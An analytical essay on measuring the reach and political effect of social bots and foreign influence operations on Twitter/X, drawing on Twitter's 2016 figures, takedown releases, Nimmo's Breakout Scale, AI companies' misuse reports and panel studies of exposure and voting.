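Edgett's other figures allow a comparison of views per tweet. At the time, Twitter had labelled 1.34 million of the 2.12 million tweets as automated. The labelled tweets made up 0.63% of all election tweets and 0.20% of the views. The remaining numbers in the table are approximate because they are calculated from his rounded figures.

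| | Tweets | Share of election tweets | Share of views | Views per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-linked, labelled at the time | 1.34 million | 0.63% | 0.20% | 140 |
| Russian-linked, not labelled at the time | 0.78 million | 0.37% | 0.29% | 350 |
| All Russian-linked automated tweets | 2.12 million | 1.0% | 0.49% | 210 |
| All election tweets | 213 million | 100% | 100% | 440 |

The average Russian-linked tweet got about half as many views as the average election tweet, and Edgett writes that these tweets consistently underperformed for their volume. But the tweets that Twitter had failed to label averaged many more views than the labeled ones, almost as many as the average election tweet. Twitter hides tweets from search results once it labels them as malicious automation, which may explain part of the difference. The accounts that Twitter missed may also have been better at looking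 like people.

A group of accounts can also have a small share of the whole discussion but a larger share of one conversation. Accounts with potential links to Russia wrote just under 5% of the tweets with the hashtag #PodestaEmails, about the leaked emails of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. Edgett says only that they received "less than 20%" of the views. If the true figure was close to 20%, these accounts were far more visible there than in the election discussion as a whole.

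The total also depends on how many accounts Twitter found. One senator's question cited the company's earlier count of roughly 37,000 accounts and 288 million views. After Twitter found another 13,512 accounts, the view count rose by more than half. The final figures still leave out any accounts that Twitter never identified or that people ran by hand.

Advertising can bring a tweet many views without retweets. In 2016, two accounts of the Russian state broadcaster RT paid to promote 1,912 tweets, which received about 192 million views. That is roughly 100,000 views each, compared with about 210 for each of the automated tweets. Only 53.5 million of the advertising views came from users in the United States, so nearly three quarters could not have affected many American voters.

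Edgett was asked how many voters the foreign campaigns had affected, and he replied that Twitter had no way to tell how the views had influenced votes. View counts also don't show who saw the tweets, and a few heavy users may have seen most of them. Surveys that measured each person's exposure provide better evidence of who saw the tweets.

### Who can get view data now

Anyone can read the view count on a single post. Collecting counts for thousands of posts is harder, because X ended most free access to its data in 2023. Companies and well-funded researchers could still buy access. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) puts the price of X's Pro tier at $5,000 a month.

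Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the law, including €40 million for failures under Article 40(12). According to Bekavac and Palmieri's summary of the decision, X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could take and for how long, and forbidden independent data collection in its terms.

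On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will speed up applications, give access free of charge and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping (automatically copying) public data. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, and an outside auditor will then check them. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, thought the plan was insufficient.

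X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. The US Justice Department applied to support X's case in September 2026, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

Free access wouldn't guarantee complete data. Bekavac and Palmieri set up accounts and recorded everything that Instagram and TikTok showed them during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the platforms' research services. Instagram's service left out 49% of the posts because it covers only accounts with a minimum number of followers. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts, including some with millions of views, became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political content.

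Bekavac and Palmieri did not test X, but the same kind of gap there would matter a great deal for research on bots. If a research service leaves out posts from suspended accounts, the data will be missing the bots that X has caught, along with their view counts.

None of these routes gives the number of different people who saw a post. A researcher would need X's internal records to find that out. In July 2025 the European Commission published detailed rules under the DSA that let vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms. The first requests were only getting under way in May 2026, when regulators met the platforms to prepare for them (European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026)). The rules cover research on systemic risks in the EU, so a team that wanted to repeat Twitter's 2016 calculation for an American election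 would probably have to connect its request to a risk in the EU.

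## Reports on networks that platforms removed

X, which can use its internal records to look for bots, said on 27 August 2026 that its safety team had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. Of these, 200 had posted about data centres in the United States. X said these accounts posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy", as Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported. Some posts claimed that data centres raise household electricity bills and strain the grid. Others were AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators growing rich at the public's expense.

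The 200 accounts were 0.1% of the farm, and X did not say what the rest had posted. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* (2026) noted that X also did not say how many views the data-centre posts had received.

### Ninety posts about electricity prices

Darren Linvill, who co-directs a research group on online disinformation at Clemson University, searched for the posts and told Business Insider what he found (Stan, 2026, *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*). He used a Clemson platform that keeps data from accounts X has suspended, and searched for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots X had published. The search returned 90 posts, all from January 2026. Most were links, several of them to local news about an auction of electricity capacity. At least 59 accounts had no engagement.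 Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said no real humans had seen the posts.

The campaign clearly failed, but the evidence doesn't show that "no real humans" saw the posts, since most tweets get a few views even if nobody reacts. The search found only 90 posts, but the 59 accounts must have written at least 118, because each posted two or three times before X suspended it. Those 59 accounts are also less than a third of the 200 that X counted.

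These gaps probably don't matter much. If all 200 accounts posted three times and each post got 100 views, a generous figure for such short-lived accounts, the total would be 60,000 views. By 1 September, X's announcement had 3.2 million, more than fifty times as many, so X's screenshots almost certainly showed the bots' cartoons to far more people than the bots did.

X's wording was more careful than some of the headlines about it. X said the accounts could manipulate the debate, not that they had, and it called the debate legitimate. It said it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules, and Linvill's evidence suggests it stopped these accounts almost immediately. But the statement gave no dates, and the posts Linvill found were seven months old. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that rely on data centres. X did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

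Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. A few hundred posts that drew no reactions in January can hardly explain that rise.

### The typical tweet and the popular one

Twitter used to let outsiders check such claims more thoroughly. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls that platforms often gave researchers data on removed networks, and calls X's August announcement its first public takedown in years. DiResta has a stake in defending this research, having worked on it at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published more than 70 analyses of removed networks between 2019 and 2024.

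One such release came on 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought Twitter. It contained the tweets of six networks of fake accounts that had commented on that year's US midterm elections. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues analysed the tweets for Stanford and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (2022). Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes. The tweet with the most engagements had 31,303.

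| Twitter's label | Technical clues pointed to | Accounts | Tweets | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAC1 | China | 3 | 396 | 78 likes for the best tweet |
| APAC2 | China | 22 | 255,604 | 486,189 likes in total |
| APAC3 | China | 1,872 | 310,043 | Small for tweets about elections |
| MENA1 | Iran | 37 | 109,410 | No total published |
| MENA2 | Iran and Israel | 16 | 24,579 | 1,359,772 likes in total |
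| MENA3 | Iran | 5 | 5,832 | 612 engagements for the best tweet of its main campaigning account |

The 84% figure alone would suggest that nobody was listening, while the top tweet alone would suggest that a foreign network had found a mass audience. The median tweet had no likes, but the average was at least 2.6 per tweet, counting only the likes received by the two networks with published totals.

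The MENA2 network had 16 of the 1,955 accounts and wrote 3.5% of the tweets, but its tweets averaged 55 likes each, compared with about two for the APAC2 network. One MENA2 account, @AliciaSmith987, had 24,319 followers and several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements. It used hashtags such as #FBR ("Follow-Back Resistance"), which opponents of Donald Trump used to find and follow one another. Its most retweeted post, a joke that the best horror story was "Trump's America", got 5,452 retweets, probably from people who already disliked Trump.

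The 84% figure may also understate the networks' success. Many of the tweets were retweets of other people's posts, and likes on a retweet normally go to the original post. One APAC2 account with 732 followers made more than 300 retweets a day. A fairer figure would cover only original posts.

DiResta and colleagues concluded that the networks had not achieved significant engagement and that real Americans dominated the conversations the networks tried to join. That is right for the six networks together, but one account attracted more followers than many genuine activists could expect to attract.

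### Accounts that broke through

The best-known fake accounts of the 2016 election did much better. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that paid people to pose as Americans online, set up one of them, @TEN_GOP, in November 2015 and presented it as the unofficial Twitter account of Tennessee Republicans. Symantec's *Twitterbots* found that people seem to have run it by hand, so it was probably not a social bot. It is still a useful comparison because it shows how a fake account scores on these measures when it finds an audience.

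Symantec counted 10,794 tweets by @TEN_GOP and over six million retweets of them, or more than 550 retweets per tweet. The automated Russian-linked accounts that Twitter reported to Congress averaged only about 210 views per tweet. Just 1,850 of @TEN_GOP's retweets came from other accounts in the same dataset, so the network's own retweets made up very little of the total. Bots outside the dataset may have added to it.

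The account had at least 143,552 followers by the time Twitter closed it in August 2017, according to Talking Points Memo's *Russian Troll Farm Ran Twitter Account Posting In Tennessee GOP’s Name*. The state party's real account had 13,369.

DFRLab's *How A Russian Troll Fooled America* traces how the account grew. It posted patriotic messages and partisan attacks, and it praised and mentioned far-right commentators such as Ann Coulter, who sometimes retweeted it in return. Those retweets made it look like an established member of the movement. Prominent people in Trump's circle then shared its posts, including Michael Flynn, Donald Trump Jr. and the campaign manager Kellyanne Conway. The Bangor Daily News (2017) also names the rapper Nicki Minaj and the television host Chris Hayes, and says there is no evidence that any of the prominent sharers knew who ran the account. Journalists at the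 Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and HuffPost quoted it as a conservative voice.

@Jenn_Abrams, another of the agency's accounts, posed as an outspoken American blogger. The Daily Beast found that it had nearly 70,000 followers at one point and had appeared in articles by dozens of outlets, including CNN, the BBC and the Washington Post. In *Jenna Abrams*, the Independent admitted that it had quoted the account, as a Trump supporter, in a story about Conway kneeling on a sofa in the Oval Office. Another outlet devoted a short article to the account's tweet about Kim Kardashian. Such articles publicized the account, but quoting it on these subjects may do little for a political cause.

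These two accounts are famous because they succeeded, so their results are not good evidence of how well the agency's hundreds of other accounts typically did.

### How one pick-up changes reach

Flynn's retweet of @TEN_GOP's post of an advertisement attacking Hillary Clinton was one of more than 13,000, but it put the post in front of his followers. A newspaper that quotes a post adds nothing to the retweet count, and Twitter's view count doesn't include people who read the post only there.

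Articles that cite an account's tweets can spread on their own. Media Matters, a group that campaigns against conservative media, found in *Fake news purveyors regularly cited a Twitter account* that fake-news sites' articles citing @TEN_GOP had at least 330,000 engagements on Facebook. People were reacting to whole articles, which may have included much else, so the engagements can't be credited to the tweets alone. But a ranking by retweets would not count any of them.

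DFRLab's *From Troll Farm to Trump* (2017) follows one false claim in more detail. On 10 October 2016 WikiLeaks published a batch of emails stolen from John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman. One quoted a Newsweek article that said criticism of Clinton over the deadly attack on Americans in Benghazi was legitimate. An anonymous account, @Republic2016, tweeted an image of the passage as if Podesta had written it. Someone posted the same image on Reddit, and "Microchip", a user who ran bots, tweeted it and quickly got over 2,000 retweets. @TEN_GOP tweeted it a few minutes after Microchip.

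A few hours later, Trump read the passage aloud at a rally in Pennsylvania. A writer for the Russian state outlet Sputnik had published the same mistake and later said it came from @TEN_GOP's tweet. Trump's source is unknown. DFRLab considers @TEN_GOP a plausible source, but the Reddit post, Microchip's tweet and several other accounts are also plausible, and only members of the campaign could confirm which it was.

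Microchip did the most to spread the claim on Twitter, but the Sputnik writer took it from @TEN_GOP. An analyst who ranked the tweets by retweets would have looked at the wrong account for Sputnik's source. If Trump's staff had also used @TEN_GOP's tweet, one reader would have mattered more than everyone who retweeted it.

### The Breakout Scale

Cases like this led the investigator Ben Nimmo to propose a measure based on where a message travels instead of how many reactions it gets. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, argues that engagement totals mislead because they usually cover only one platform, can include reactions from fake accounts, and leave out people who are not on social media. News reports said that up to 126 million Americans might have seen the Internet Research Agency's content on Facebook. Nimmo accepts this as a sign that the operation was big, but not as a measure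 of its impact.

To use the scale, an investigator finds the "insertion point", the community where the operators first planted the message. The investigator then looks for "breakouts", moments when people outside the operation carried the message to a new community, platform or medium. The furthest breakout determines the category.

| Category | What has to happen | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
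| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and died within hours |
| Two | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | "Spamouflage", a pro-Chinese network, used hundreds of accounts on three platforms, but only its own accounts reacted |
| Three | It spreads among communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the mainstream media covered them |
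| Four | Mainstream media report or quote it | Reuters briefly reported a false story from an Iranian operation |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | Trump repeated a claim about Google that Sputnik had promoted |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russian hackers' theft of Democratic Party emails led party officials to resign |

Operations can move down the scale as well as up. Nimmo puts the Internet Research Agency in the highest category in late 2016, but says it had only limited spread on a single platform by October 2019. Operations usually stay in Category Three only briefly, because a story that spreads on several platforms tends to attract reporters.

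The scale and a count of likes can give opposite rankings, as two of the 2022 networks show. MENA2 had 1.36 million likes but, on the published evidence, stayed on Twitter, which would put it in Category Two. No tweet from 10Votes81, the main campaigning account in MENA3, got more than 612 engagements. But the account's logo appeared among the partners of a real voting-rights event, a candidate for county office in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets. If the station quoted the tweet in a broadcast, MENA3 would be in Category Four. The scale does not, however, distinguish one television report from a hundred.

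Nimmo describes the categories as measures of potential impact. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston. An invitation to one of them encouraged people to bring guns, which was enough for Category Six, the highest category. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally, about 60 came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt. Category Six was a sensible warning before the event, but it would greatly overstate the agency's actual impact.

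Hostile coverage is also hard to classify. Nimmo counts it as a breakout because even a critical article can introduce an account to new readers. Applied literally, this rule would move the data-centre posts from January 2026 up to Category Four that August, when newspapers reported them. But the coverage was about X's discovery, and it came with a warning. An analyst has to decide whether the media spread the message or only reported that someone had tried to spread it.

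The scale also depends on identifying bots correctly, because a breakout counts only if people outside the operation caused it.

### How companies use the scale

AI companies now publish reports on people who misuse their products, and some apply Nimmo's categories. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. One group, which OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs", wrote comments and drew cartoons criticising American trade policy. OpenAI rated it Category One because its posts appeared only on X and most had little or no observable engagement.

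The other group, "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote about electricity prices. OpenAI linked it to a Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Its posts on X used #capacityauction and came with cartoons and links to real news stories, as did the posts Linvill later found. The two were very probably the same campaign, although neither X nor OpenAI has published enough to confirm it. OpenAI reported "no evidence of meaningful breakout" but gave no category. Under Nimmo's definition, an operation can move up a category just by opening accounts on another platform. This group's content appeared on several platforms, which would put it in Category Two even if nobody noticed it.

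OpenAI could see the operators' requests to ChatGPT, including drafts of their internal work reports. One explained how to build believable accounts on Facebook and use its groups, hashtags and advertising. This is unusually good evidence of what the operators intended, but it doesn't show whether the Facebook plan worked. OpenAI had to find the finished posts on other companies' platforms, so it could have missed some that people read. Like X, OpenAI depends on data centres, and its report calls them a foundation of American technological leadership.

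Anthropic raised a different objection to the scale in its 2025 report on the commercial operation that used Claude to manage fake accounts. Those accounts tried to build relationships with real users over time and did not need any post to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes Anthropic's call for measures suited to such operations, and proposes a framework that also considers how far fake accounts have become part of a community and how individuals interact with AI. An account that slowly wins the trust of thirty people in a local group could get hardly any retweets, remain in Category One, and still affect what those people think. Measuring that effect would require following them, which the companies' reports don't do.

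### What early removal hides

DiResta sums up years of such work by saying that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". A count of 200,000 accounts, a total of 705,864 tweets and a batch of requests to ChatGPT are all evidence of effort. But a lack of impact at the time of removal doesn't show that an operation was harmless, because the platform may have stopped it before it could gain an audience.

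The data-centre accounts in Linvill's search posted two or three times each, while @TEN_GOP posted nearly 11,000 tweets over 21 months. According to BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Was Warned Repeatedly About This Fake Account*, Twitter took 11 months to close @TEN_GOP after the real Tennessee Republican Party reported it. If Twitter had closed the account after the first complaint, in September 2016, it would not have tweeted the Benghazi passage or the advertisement that Flynn shared.

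DiResta and colleagues credit Twitter's staff with stopping the midterm networks before they gained significant reach. They may be right, but the data don't include similar networks that Twitter left alone. Many of the removed accounts would probably have had no audience even if they had kept posting. Comparing accounts that had survived for the same length of time would help to separate the effect of removal from an ordinary failure to attract an audience.

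Platforms also choose which operations to make public. A company has more reason to publicise networks it caught early than one that fooled its users for two years. The Russian news outlet RBC, not Twitter, exposed @TEN_GOP in October 2017, with information from a whistle-blower. Published takedowns may therefore over-represent failed operations. But a company that wants to show that a threat is serious could select the most alarming cases, so the direction of the bias isn't certain.

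Outside analysts lack the platform's technical evidence even when they have a full set of tweets. DiResta and colleagues could not examine the signals that had led Twitter to link the networks to China and Iran, and they warn that a skilled operator can fake a location. But they could look beyond Twitter, and they found what appeared to be 10Votes81's account on Reddit, where it seemed to moderate a political forum and had earned more than 150,000 points from other users' votes. The operation would have seemed much smaller if judged only by its 2,244 Twitter followers.

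For the data-centre campaign, OpenAI saw the operators' requests, Linvill saw some of the posts, and X has the view counts for all of them. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reported in August that Linvill had told reporters, before X's announcement, that Clemson's researchers had not found much Chinese activity on the subject. X could show how many times people saw the posts by publishing the view counts for the 200 accounts, excluding views by its own staff.

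## Studies of political attitudes and behaviour

If X published the view counts for the data-centre posts, the counts would show how often the posts had appeared on screens, but not whether seeing them changed what people thought or did. To find that out, a researcher has to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't, and measure what both groups thought or did before and after.

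The comparison group matters because opinions move during a campaign anyway. Suppose support for a candidate rises from 40% to 46% among people who saw a bot's posts, and from 40% to 45% among similar people who didn't. Only one of the six points could be due to the posts:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{saw posts}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{did not}}$$

This method, called difference in differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the posts. That is often doubtful, because people choose whom to follow, and those who see a bot's posts usually differ from those who don't.

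*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment that randomly assigned American users to X's ranked or chronological feed. The final survey was completed by 4,965 of them. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Their party identification didn't change, and switching the ranked feed off had no detectable effect on attitudes. The experiment was not about bots, but it showed that changing how X chose a person's posts for seven weeks had a small effect, and a few posts from a bot are a much smaller change.

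### Russian accounts and the 2016 vote

Nobody could ethically run such an experiment with foreign propaganda during an election, so the main studies of Russia's Internet Research Agency compare people who happened to come across its accounts with people who didn't. These accounts were not social bots, but the studies are the closest available evidence of how social bots might affect voters.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied a panel of 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them from April 2016 until just before the November election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The respondents had shared their Twitter names, so the team could collect about 1.2 billion posts that the accounts they followed had written or retweeted in the eight months before the election.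 The team then searched these for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.

In this study, "exposure" means that a post could have appeared in someone's feed, whether or not the person saw it. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, that a person who follows ten accounts and visits every day will see all their posts, while one who follows 10,000 and visits monthly will see few of them. The exposure figures are therefore upper limits on how many posts people saw.

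About 63% of the respondents could have seen at least one Russian post, from which the team estimated that 32 million Americans could have done so. But the most exposed 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and the most exposed 10% accounted for 98%. The published totals imply that the 15 or so most exposed people each had over 31,000 Russian posts in their feeds, around 140 a day. The least exposed 90% averaged about ten posts each over eight months.

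By election day, 75% to 80% of respondents' exposures to the Russian posts came through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed. Retweets therefore helped the agency reach people who had never chosen to follow it.

In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds had an average of about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of Russian posts was zero. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

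#### No detectable change in attitudes or votes

The team measured each respondent's position on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, along with their ideology and how far apart they thought the candidates were. People with more Russian posts in their feeds had not changed more since April, and for 17 of the 18 outcomes the team could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

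To estimate the effect on votes, the team compared each respondent's preference between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in April with their vote in November. It estimated that the Russian posts had changed Trump's vote among the respondents by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. This estimate is close to zero and slightly in Clinton's favour, but the data are also compatible with a small gain for Trump.

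About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the top of that interval, 0.78 points among Twitter users, is about 0.16 points among all voters (if users and non-users voted at the same rate). Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other moves the margin by two votes, so the margin would change by about 0.3 points. Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points, so the study can't exclude an effect large enough to change the result there. But Clinton would also have needed at least one more state, and Trump won each of the others by 0.7 points or more. An effect within the interval could therefore have changed the result of the election only if it was concentrated in the closest states.

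#### Objections to the null result

Few of the people exposed to the Russian posts had votes that the posts could have changed. A strong Republican who already preferred Trump to Clinton in April, for example, could not be won over to Trump. Eady and colleagues say that their estimates might have been different if other people had received the posts. The study is therefore good evidence that this campaign changed few votes, but much weaker evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

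Some effects may also have come too early for the study to detect. @TEN_GOP opened five months before the first survey, so anyone it had persuaded by April would have started the study with their new opinion.

The measure of exposure is also rough. If many of the "exposed" people never saw the posts, the two groups were more alike than they appear, and a real effect would look smaller than it was. Even with a precise measure, the study would not have been an experiment, because respondents chose which accounts to follow. The team stresses that it can't confidently interpret the relationship as causal.

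The most common public objection was that the study covered the wrong platform. CJR, a magazine about journalism, quotes the Esquire writer Jack Holmes, who asked why anyone would study Twitter when Facebook had been the focus of the Russian campaign. Tucker also told Hendrix that the results don't apply to Facebook, or to the hacking and leaking of Democratic Party emails. This is a fair limit on the conclusion, but it doesn't weaken the finding about Twitter.

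### A smaller study from 2017

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, asked a similar question with data from a year after the election. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week, and surveyed them again a month later. Twitter identified the Russian accounts for the researchers, who could then find the respondents who had interacted with one between the surveys. They counted likes and retweets as interactions, but also following a Russian account or following someone who mentioned one.

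One study compared 44 people who first interacted with a Russian account during a one-month period to 1,106 people who never had. The groups did not differ significantly on any of six outcomes, which included feelings about the other party, political opinions and the number of political accounts a person followed. Among respondents who had interacted with the Russian accounts, these interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets on average.

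But 44 people are too few to show a small effect. In a simple comparison with 1,106 others, a difference would have to be at least 0.4 standard deviations for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than three times the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found from switching on the ranked feed. Bail and colleagues also used a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, which raised the number of people who had interacted to 213. They again found no effect, but a comparison of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. For this period they had only one outcome, a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

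Some of the 1,106 may also have seen Russian posts. Twitter had deleted the Russian accounts' posts and the retweets of them, so the researchers couldn't tell who had seen one through a friend's retweet. They tested how much the missing retweets could matter and thought them unlikely to change the findings. The sample had no independents, whose opinions may be easier to change, and the surveys didn't ask how people had voted.

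### Effects on discussion

*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper in which researchers found that Twitter users changed how often they tweeted and the tone of their tweets after the Internet Research Agency's fake accounts contacted them. The researchers call this finding correlational.

The most detailed work on bots and discussion is *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024), which collected 201,010 tweets about protests by the climate group Extinction Rebellion in November and December 2019. It compared 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot with 184 similar users who hadn't, for 30 days before and after.

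After contact with a bot, people's tweets about the protests became more negative than those of the comparison group. People who had replied to bots that resembled political campaigners tweeted more, and those who had replied to other bots tweeted less. Support for the protests didn't change. Among people who had contact with a bot, 7% switched between support and opposition, compared with 6% of the others. The researchers didn't measure voting or attendance at protests.

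A more negative tone is also a poor measure of political opinion. The team scored tone with software that rates the words in a tweet, so a committed activist furious about climate policy would get a low score.

Another weakness of the comparison is that people in the first group chose to reply to a bot, and someone who replies to a stranger during a heated protest may already be in an argumentative mood. The researchers matched people on profile figures such as followers and number of posts, but not on their earlier tone or on whether they had just replied to a human. Comparing people who replied to bots with people who replied to humans at the same time would separate the effect of bots from the effect of arguing. The team checked that the two groups' tone had been moving in parallel before the contact, but the test only just passed (p = 0.076).

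The bot labels are also doubtful. The team used Botometer and its own classifiers to class 48% of the accounts as bots, but many of these accounts probably belonged to very active people.

#### Who sets the tone

Li and colleagues also tested whether bots' tweets predicted humans' tweets about half an hour later. Their result on tone changed between versions of the paper. The preprint, *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024), used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series improve the prediction of another. In these tests, the tone of bots' tweets predicted the tone of humans' tweets in three of the four bursts of discussion examined, while humans' tone predicted bots' tone in only one.

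The published version used a different model that also accounted for activity around major news outlets. In this model, the humans' tone predicted the bots' tone in three bursts, and the bots' tone predicted the humans' in only one. This reversed the conclusion about who influenced whom, although the tweets were the same. The published model is better suited to the data, but neither model can show causation. If bots react to a news story within five minutes and people take half an hour, the bots' tweets will predict the people's tweets even if nobody reads them.

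#### Ties between activists

The same researchers later studied whether bots weaken the ties between activists. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, mapped who retweeted or quoted whom during the Black Lives Matter protests on 7 and 8 June 2020, and again on the first two days of September. One of their measures is the clustering coefficient, the share of a person's contacts who are also linked to each other:

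$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i - 1)}$$

Here *kᵢ* is the number of contacts and *eᵢ* is the number of links between them. A person with four contacts, three pairs of whom are linked, has a coefficient of 6/12, or 0.5. For communities, the researchers measured the number of links between humans as a share of all possible links between them.

They tested whether people and communities with more links to bots in June lost more of these human links by September. The table shows their main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The two columns use different scales. Negative numbers mean that more contact with bots went with a larger loss. An estimate smaller in size than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

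| Estimate | 3,291 people | 642 communities |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with bots, no controls | −0.28 (0.03) | −0.87 (0.15) |
| Contact with bots, with controls | −0.04 (0.02) | −0.71 (0.18) |
| Extra loss among supporters of the movement | −0.22 (0.05) | −0.44 (0.31) |
| Same, counting only retweets about the movement in September (714 people, 462 communities) | −0.04 (0.04) | −0.50 (0.37) |

The relationship nearly disappears for individuals once the model includes controls, mainly for how clustered their contacts had been in May, but it weakens less for communities. The researchers report that the loss was concentrated among the movement's supporters, but of the four estimates of this, only the one for individuals in the main analysis is clearly different from zero.

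Even the result for communities may have a simpler explanation. The researchers controlled for how dense a community had been in May, but not in June. A community whose members retweeted one another heavily in June would have had many links to bots and many links between humans, and its density could have fallen more once the protests died down. Average clustering among humans in the whole network was about the same in June and September (0.029 and 0.030), although the June network covered only posts about the movement.

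The study is about retweets between people, which are at best a rough sign of friendship or solidarity. It has no data on whether these people went on protesting or how they voted that November. In the June network, 55% of the accounts counted as bots, so "contact with bots" may largely mean contact with very active supporters.

### What five retweets could do

None of these studies gives a rate at which a bot's posts change minds, so any estimate for a single post depends on invented numbers. Suppose a bot's post gets five retweets and 2,000 views, each by a different person, and changes the mind of one viewer in 1,000:

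$$2{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 2 \text{ people}$$

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. The figures are illustrations, not estimates of any real case.

| Assumption | People who change their minds |
|---|---|
| 2,000 viewers, 1 in 1,000 persuaded | 2 |
| Ten retweets and twice the views | 4 |
| 200 views | 0.2 |
| 40,000 views | 40 |
| Everyone saw the post twice, so only 1,000 people did | 1 |
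| Only one viewer in ten is open to persuasion | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 persuaded | 0.2 |
| 7 in 1,000 persuaded | 14 |

A result of 0.2 means about one person for every five such posts. The rate of 7 in 1,000 is generous. It comes from experiments with targeted political advertising, for which Eady and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.7 percentage points that is not clearly different from zero.

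The retweet count matters least in estimating how many people a post persuades, because analysts know it exactly and doubling it only doubles the estimate. The number of views can vary far more. In the earlier example of Gina and Hugo, five retweets brought one post five views and the other 40,000. Analysts can often look up the views, but no platform publishes the share of viewers who changed their minds. If a post with five retweets gets 200 views and persuades 1 in 10,000 viewers, it persuades 0.02 people. If it gets 40,000 views and persuades 7 in 1,000, it persuades 280 people, or 14,000 times as many.

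If a post changes two people's minds, it doesn't necessarily produce two votes that could affect an election. Those people may not vote or may live in a state that isn't close, and other viewers may react against the post and move the other way.

Multiplying the result for one post by the number of posts in a campaign works only if each post reaches new people. Suppose 1,000 posts get 2,000 views each, and each person reached has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being persuaded, however many of the posts they see. If the two million views come from different people, 2,000 of them change their minds. If the views come from 100,000 people, 100 do.

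Eady and colleagues' data make it unlikely that every further post has the same chance of persuading someone. If each Russian post in a respondent's feed had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of changing that person's mind, up to about 9% of respondents would have changed their minds, but the top of the interval for votes is 0.78 percentage points. The test is imperfect because many of the most exposed people already agreed with the posts and others never saw them. Still, repeated posts to the same few people clearly have less effect than multiplying the number of posts by a fixed chance of persuasion would suggest.

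### How a post with few retweets could still matter

The arithmetic covers only people who saw the post on the platform and changed their minds because of it. A post can also have an effect through someone who passes it on to a much larger audience. Eady and colleagues' method, which compares people who had fake accounts' posts in their feeds with people who didn't, would miss most of this effect. If a newspaper quotes a fake account, both groups may read the article, so the comparison shows no difference.

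The route through journalists is the easiest of these to check, because the article has a date and names or quotes the account. Editors may know how many people read it. The articles that quoted @TEN_GOP show that the account reached a wider public, but a researcher would still need to survey readers to show that the articles changed opinions.

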